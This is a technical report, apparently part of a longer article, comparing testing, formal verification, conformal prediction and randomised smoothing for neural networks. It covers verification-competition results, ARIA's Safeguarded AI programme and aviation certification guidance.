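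Monitoring a system in use can still be useful when its makers have a guarantee, because the guarantee holds only while the world model is accurate. Monitoring demand on the power line, for example, would show when demand rose above 80 and the proof no longer applied. The first critic therefore went too far in saying that a real guarantee would make monitoring pointless.

In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds agrees with Dickson about biology. He welcomes using AI to write verified software but says this can't replace work on the safety of AI itself. He also says that building only verified tools instead of generally capable AI would be uncompetitive.

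Like the proposal's supporters, Dickson favours proving that code is free of internal bugs, especially as AI systems begin to run power plants and water supplies. The two sides disagree mainly about whether anyone can soon build world models good enough for biology, human behaviour or an AI that acts freely in the world. So far the critics have the better evidence, because nobody has produced such a model. The proposal is much more plausible for a narrow system with well-measured physics, like the power line.

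### ARIA's change of course

Dalrymple led Safeguarded AI, an ARIA programme based on similar ideas. One part was to develop mathematical tools for writing models, specifications and proofs. Another was to train AI systems to use them. DevelopmentAid's *Safeguarded AI Programme* (2025) lists a budget of £18 million for a single team to lead the training work. In its *TA2 Phase 2 programme solicitation call*, ARIA planned for that work to run from the beginning of 2026 to the end of 2027.

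ARIA cancelled this part in late 2025, shortly before applications closed. ARIA (2025) explained that it expected ordinary progress in AI to provide many of the necessary abilities soon, so a dedicated team was worth much less than before. It would probably have selected no one even if it had continued.

Dalrymple has since handed over the leadership, and the revised programme thesis, Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, names Nora Ammann as programme director. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the thesis has since May 2026 focused more sharply on a larger set of mathematical tools and their use in cybersecurity. A call for proposals from the same month, which led to Keystone, asks teams to use AI to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs.

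ARIA attributes the change to the speed of AI progress, not to doubts about world models. But the programme now starts with software, where people can write down exactly what they want. It still plans to demonstrate its tools in at least one critical area, such as secure software, grid balancing or clinical trials. A proof about real outcomes in grid balancing or clinical trials would again need a world model.

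## Choosing and combining the methods

Anyone approving a learned system has a limited budget and can't apply every method in full. The closest thing to a direct comparison of testing and proof is the yearly neural-network verification competition, whose entrants include both verifiers that construct proofs and SobolBox, which only samples and searches.

### Sampling and proof on the same problems

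Kaulen and colleagues report that in the main track of the 2025 competition, SobolBox found 317 counterexamples and the winner, α,β-CROWN, found 1,082. SobolBox also gave 55 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, while α,β-CROWN gave none. But SobolBox entered only nine of the 16 benchmarks, so a fair comparison has to leave out the other seven. The table does this for 2025, and for 2026 using results from Ladner and colleagues.

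| Counterexamples found | SobolBox | α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, all 16 benchmarks | 317 | 1,082 |
| 2025, the nine that both entered | 317 | 803 |
| 2025, the same without safeNLP | 102 | 156 |
| 2026, the 11 that both entered | 355 | 827 |
| 2026, the same without safeNLP | 152 | 165 |

The benchmark safeNLP, which checks small sentence classifiers, has more false properties than all the other shared benchmarks together, so it dominates the totals. Without it, SobolBox found nearly as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN in 2026. Most of SobolBox's improvement since 2025 on the remaining benchmarks came from one made of logic puzzles written as networks. It found 10 of the 50 solutions in 2025 and 49 in 2026, when it had a new search mode for inputs that must be 0 or 1. Without the puzzles as well, SobolBox found 92 counterexamples in 2025 and α,β-CROWN found 106. In 2026 they found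 103 and 115.

SobolBox did much worse when it claimed that properties were true. In 2025 it answered "proved" for 816 of the 1,080 safeNLP properties. Since α,β-CROWN refuted 647 of the 1,080, at least 383 of those answers must have been wrong. Under the strict scoring rule, the organisers penalised only 21 of them. When they allowed an error of 0.000001 in rechecking counterexamples, they penalised 403, and the number of SobolBox's penalised answers across all benchmarks rose from 55 to 437. In 2026 SobolBox claimed no proofs on safeNLP and gave only two wrong answers overall. α,β-CROWN gave one, on a benchmark with deliberately hidden counterexamples.

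SuperSimple, the minimal entrant, found all 662 safeNLP counterexamples in 2026 with a gradient attack, so finding them doesn't require a proof method. SobolBox, which treats the network as a black box and doesn't use its gradients, found 203. Working without gradients is a handicap in a competition where every tool can read the weights, but it would be an advantage if the tester could see only the outputs.

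Across the 17 benchmarks that SuperSimple entered, this simple attack found 1,007 counterexamples, about 93% as many as the 1,087 found by the best verifier, α,β-CROWN. The difference of 80 consists of 45 hidden counterexamples, 16 logic puzzles, nine ACAS Xu problems, six problems about power grids and four about image classifiers. The percentage may not hold for other networks, because some benchmark makers remove problems that an attack can solve. The makers of the power-grid benchmark, for example, adjusted it until a simple gradient attack failed.

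### Searching first and proving the rest

These results support attacking every property first, trying quick bounds on those the attack doesn't refute, and running a full verifier only on the rest. Suppose a team has 1,000 properties, of which 200 are false. An attack that takes one second per property refutes 180 of them. Quick bounds, also at one second each, prove 400 of the remaining 820. The full verifier then needs 100 seconds for each of the last 420, and the whole job takes about 12 hours. Running the full verifier on all 1,000 would take about 28 hours.

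A second reason to attack first is that if the team repairs the network after finding a counterexample, proofs about the old weights no longer apply. In *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models*, Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues argue that the effort of proof is justified because it is needed only once unless the model changes. That argument is weak for a network updated every week. They suggest incremental verification, which would reuse earlier work after each change. Until that is routine, it makes sense to start laborious proofs only after attacks stop finding counterexamples and the weights are final.

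Some properties will remain undecided. For these, the team can allow more time, split the input region, or accept a proof for a smaller region. It can also test them on random inputs, but it should report the resulting confidence bounds separately from the proofs.

### Proving a limit on the failing share

When a property holds for nearly every input but not all of them, the useful question is what share of inputs fail. In *Checking Probabilistic Properties of Neural Networks via Symbolic Methods and Sampling* (2019), Mangal, Nori and Orso argued that requirements for a whole network should generally be stated in terms of this share, because training is itself a random process and a trained network is very unlikely to be right on every possible input. They expected that checking such requirements would need both sampling and analysis of the network.

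A verifier that splits input ranges can directly compute bounds on the share of inputs that fail. For example, if x is drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, the network y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) breaks the claim y ≤ 0.9 on 10% of inputs. Since x and −x give the same output, the verifier only needs to split the range from 0 to 1. After each split, it marks a piece as safe if y ≤ 0.9 throughout, marks it as failing if y > 0.9 throughout, and otherwise halves it again.

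| Halvings | Proved safe | Proved failing | Undecided | Failing share lies between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 0% | 25% | 0% and 25% |
| 4 | 87.5% | 6.25% | 6.25% | 6.25% and 12.5% |
| 6 | 89.1% | 9.4% | 1.6% | 9.4% and 10.9% |

Both limits are certain as long as x is uniformly distributed. For another distribution D, the verifier adds up the probability of each piece under D, which is easy when the pieces are boxes and the inputs are independent.

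With one input, only the piece around 0.9 on each side stays undecided. With five inputs, the border between safe and failing inputs is a four-dimensional surface. If the verifier divides each input's range into 128 parts, a simple border passes through at least 128⁴ boxes, or about 270 million. The method therefore suits networks with few inputs.

Random tests can take over where splitting becomes too expensive. Suppose the verifier has proved the property for all but a share u of the inputs, measured by D. The tester draws inputs from D, discards those in the proved part without running the network, and runs n tests in the rest. If none fails, the 95% bound on the overall failure probability is

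u × 3/n

With u = 0.001 and n = 3,000, this gives one in a million, for which plain sampling would need 3 million tests.

The proof also makes the result less sensitive to errors in D. Inputs in the proved part can't fail however often they occur, so an error in D matters only if it changes the weight u of the unproved part or the mix of inputs inside it. A cautious tester can set u deliberately high. However, an attacker can still choose every input from the unproved part. Mangal and colleagues suggest calling a network robust if it fails only on very unlikely inputs, but this is reasonable only where nobody is looking for those inputs.

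### Conformal prediction

When a network is too large for either kind of splitting, a tester can still use conformal prediction to get a statistical limit on a quantity the network produces. This method requires very few assumptions.

Suppose a tester draws 999 altered versions of a photograph at random from the allowed region and records the classifier's safety margin for each. The lowest margin is 0.4. The tester then draws one more version. Before anyone looks at the results, each of the 1,000 versions is equally likely to have the lowest margin, so the chance that the new version's margin falls below the other 999 is at most 1 in 1,000. In general, for m earlier scores, the probability that a new score is no higher than the k-th smallest of them is at least k/(m + 1).

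That probability is an average over all the sets of 999 versions that the tester might have drawn. To be 95% confident about the particular set drawn, the tester has to use a limit of about 0.3%, the same as after 999 ordinary tests without a failure. Unlike pass-or-fail testing, this method gives a limit on the margin itself, and the tester doesn't need to choose a pass mark beforehand.

The same calculation can put error bars on predictions in use. Suppose a network estimates how many hours an aircraft part will last, and engineers know the true lifetimes of 99 parts not used in training. They sort the 99 errors and find that the 95th smallest is 120 hours. If the next part comes from the same population, its estimate has at least a 95% probability of being within 120 hours of the truth. This probability is also an average, so the error bars could cover the truth every time for the 80%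 of parts that fly ordinary routes and only 75% of the time for the other 20%.

The verifier NNV's probabilistic method is conformal. The 2025 competition results show why probabilistic verdicts need their own label. On a benchmark of image classifiers with 100 classes, NNV answered "proved" for 190 of 200 properties. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 29 of the 200, so at least 19 of NNV's answers were false. Kaulen and colleagues don't say which of NNV's methods produced the false answers. But a conformal result would allow this sort of error, because it is about a randomly altered photograph, while the properties cover every alteration. In 2026 NNV reported 93 proofs on the same benchmark and received no penalties.

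### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing replaces the classifier with a steadier one, then uses samples to reach a conclusion about every small change to an input, including one that an attacker chooses. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter gave the standard form of this guarantee in 2019.

A *smoothed classifier* can be built from any image classifier. It returns the label that the original classifier would give most often over infinitely many noisy copies of the image. Each copy is made by adding random noise to every pixel value, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. In practice, a program classifies many noisy copies and returns the most frequent label as an estimate.

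Suppose the original classifier gives the label "sloth" to a noisy copy with probability p, which is more than one half. The smoothed classifier then answers "sloth" for every changed image whose distance from the original is less than

σΦ⁻¹(p)

The distance here is Euclidean, meaning the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values. Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.977) is about 2.

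The formula comes from the worst arrangement of labels consistent with p, the one in which the share of "sloth" labels falls fastest as an attacker moves the image. In that arrangement, a flat boundary separates the "sloth" images from all the others, and the original lies Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations from it. If p is 97.7%, the boundary is 2σ away. Moving the image σ towards the boundary lowers the share to 84%, and moving it 2σ lowers the share to 50%, where another label could win.

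The only unknown is p, which a tester can estimate by sampling. If all of 100,000 noisy copies receive the same label, then with 99.9% confidence

p ≥ 0.001^(1/100,000) ≈ 0.99993

and Φ⁻¹(0.99993) is about 3.8, so the guarantee extends to a distance of 3.8σ. A million copies that all agree would extend it only to about 4.35σ. If p is just 90%, the distance is 1.28σ.

With pixel values from 0 to 1 and σ = 0.25, a distance of 3.8σ is 0.95. On a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, this distance covers every change that alters each of the 3,072 values by up to 0.017, or 4.4/255. On an image with 150,528 values, it covers only 0.6/255 per value, because the same change to each value adds up to a larger distance when there are more values. A larger σ gives a larger distance, but the classifier must then recognise noisier images and makes more mistakes.

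Randomized smoothing needs only the classifier's outputs, so it works on networks of any size and without access to their weights. It takes 100,000 runs per image, and each certificate has a small chance of being wrong. A tester who certifies 10,000 images at 99.9% confidence each should allow for about ten wrong certificates. The guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier, so it does not cover the original network if a company ships that instead.

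### What each result depends on

| Result | What it covers | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| "Proved" by a verifier | Every input in the region | The verifier, the arithmetic and the stated property |
| No failure in n random tests | New inputs from D, on average | D, independent tests and a reliable judge |
| Most of the region proved, the rest sampled | New inputs from D, on average | The verifier, and D in the unproved part |
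| Conformal limit | The next input, on average | The next input coming from the same source as the earlier ones |
| Smoothing certificate | Every change within the distance | Use of the smoothed classifier, correctly drawn noise, and a small chance of error |
| Attack that found nothing | Only the inputs it tried | – |

### A decision procedure

The choice of method depends first on whether the requirement can be written as a formula, because a verifier has nothing to prove without one, and then on practical limits.

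| Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| Does the property have a formula? | Consider a proof | Test with a judge, and look for provable limits in the surrounding software |
| Are the network's weights available? | Use gradient attacks and a verifier | Use sampling, black-box search, conformal prediction or smoothing |
| Do quick bounds leave few properties undecided? | Run a full verifier on those | Shrink the region, retrain for easier proofs, or use smoothing |
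| Can the budget pay for about 3/p tests, where p is the highest acceptable failure rate? | Random tests may be enough | Prove most of the region and sample the rest |
| Might someone choose inputs to cause a failure? | Rely on proofs or smoothing, and attack the system as well | A limit on the failure probability may be enough |
| Can the budget pay for days of computing? | Add branch and bound, and check the proofs independently | Attack, then use quick bounds, and report what is undecided |

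This table uses quick bounds instead of size because the number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. Size does matter at the extremes. Dolcetti and colleagues contrast the competition's networks, most of which have no more than a few million parameters, with language models that have hundreds of billions.

Calculating how many tests there is time to run is often a quick way to choose between testing and proof. If each test takes one second, a system can be tested 86,400 times in a day, enough to show a failure rate below about 1 in 29,000. If the requirement is one in a thousand and no attacker is likely, a proof would be wasted effort.

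### Three examples

For a collision-avoidance network such as ACAS Xu, nearly every consideration favours proof. The properties are written as formulas, the weights are available, the network has only five inputs, and testing alone can't show that the failure rate is acceptable. In 2026 SuperSimple decided 92 of the 186 competition problems, and a full verifier can decide all of them in under six hours. Engineers would then have to examine the counterexamples, repair the network or the property, and run everything again.

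Splitting the input ranges would also reduce the testing needed to bound the failure rate. Random tests alone would need about 10¹³ runs without a failure. If a verifier proved the property for all but one in 10,000 encounters, a billion tests of the rest would be enough. At a million tests per second, that would take 17 minutes instead of four months. The engineers would still need simulated flights with imperfect sensors and slow pilots, because the proof covers only the advice, not what happens after it.

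An *image classifier* needs both testing and proof. No formula defines the right label, so only tests on fresh photographs can measure accuracy. Robustness to small changes can be written as a formula, so the team can attack it and then prove it image by image, though the proofs can take a long time. In Konstantin Kaulen's experiment with six classifiers, which Ladner and colleagues describe, α,β-CROWN left 2,994 of 60,000 properties undecided after 1,000 seconds each. On one machine, those failed attempts alone would take about 35 days.

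If the classifier is too large, smoothing is the obvious alternative. At 10,000 runs per second, certifying one image takes ten seconds, and 10,000 images take about 28 hours. Neither method covers fog or a dirty lens, so the team would have to collect photographs taken in those conditions.

Even a fully proved result for such a classifier is partly statistical. One of Kaulen's networks has a certified accuracy of 66.0% on 10,000 test images. Each certificate is a proof about one image. For new images, 66.0% is an estimate with a 95% margin of error of about 0.9 percentage points, and it applies only if they resemble the test set.

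For a *language-model agent*, no one can write "do no harm" as a formula, and the model is far too large for a verifier. Tests can measure how often the agent fails on typical tasks, but the failure rate they leave possible is still high for an agent that is used heavily. An agent that passes 3,000 representative tests may still fail as often as once in 1,000 tasks, which is ten failures a day if it handles 10,000 tasks daily.

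The team should therefore look for provable limits in the software around the model. Suppose the agent pays invoices, and every payment must go through a small program that caps the daily total at €1,000. Proving that the program works guarantees that the daily loss can't exceed €1,000, whatever the model does, as long as there is no other route to the money. Dolcetti and colleagues warn about this last condition, noting that the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting AI applications to outside tools, creates new points of attack where the parts interact. They add that a system is only as strong as its weakest component. The developers of safeNLP suggest using a small verified classifier to screen requests before they reach the large model. This would be a useful extra layer, but an attacker could try wordings outside the verified region.

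Attackers will also study the agent, so the team needs directed searches for harmful behaviour as well as random tests. Human approval and monitoring are the remaining options for anything that neither the tests nor the proved limits cover.

### What certifiers ask for

In regulated industries, the choice of methods also depends on what the regulator will accept. In 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second issue of its guidance on machine learning. EASA asks applicants to define the conditions in which the system will operate, show that their data represent those conditions, estimate how well performance will carry over to new data, and verify that the trained model is stable and robust. Formal proof can provide some of this evidence, but the guidance doesn't require it. In November 2025, EASA opened a consultation on detailed specifications for trustworthy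 AI in aviation.

SAE International and EUROCAE, which write aviation standards, have jointly drafted ARP6983 (also called ED-324), which covers the process of developing and approving aviation products that contain machine learning. It is more about how engineers should work and what they should record than about any single test. ISO/IEC 24029-2, an international standard from 2023, deals more directly with proof, describing how to select, apply and manage formal methods for assessing the robustness of neural networks. The people responsible for a product still have to decide which changes it must withstand.

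A benchmark from the manufacturer Collins Aerospace, which wrote a report on formal methods with EASA in 2023, shows what such evidence could look like. Its three networks estimate the remaining life of aircraft parts from sensor readings. Some properties require the estimate to stay stable when between 2 and 16 readings change by 5% to 40%. Others require it to move in the right direction as readings shift, or to stay within an expected range for given conditions. In 2026 seven tools decided all 62 problems, proving 45 and refuting 17. A certifier would want an explanation for each of the 17, since a 40% sensor error may be a realistic fault or more than a network should be required to tolerate.

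Dolcetti and colleagues want regulators to require guarantees before companies can sell machine-learning systems. That would push developers to use these methods, but a rule that demanded only "a formal guarantee" would be easy to satisfy with a trivial one. A manufacturer could fully comply by proving that its classifier withstands camera movements of a hundredth of a millimetre, as several tools did in the competition. Regulators would therefore have to review the property and the input region as closely as the proof.
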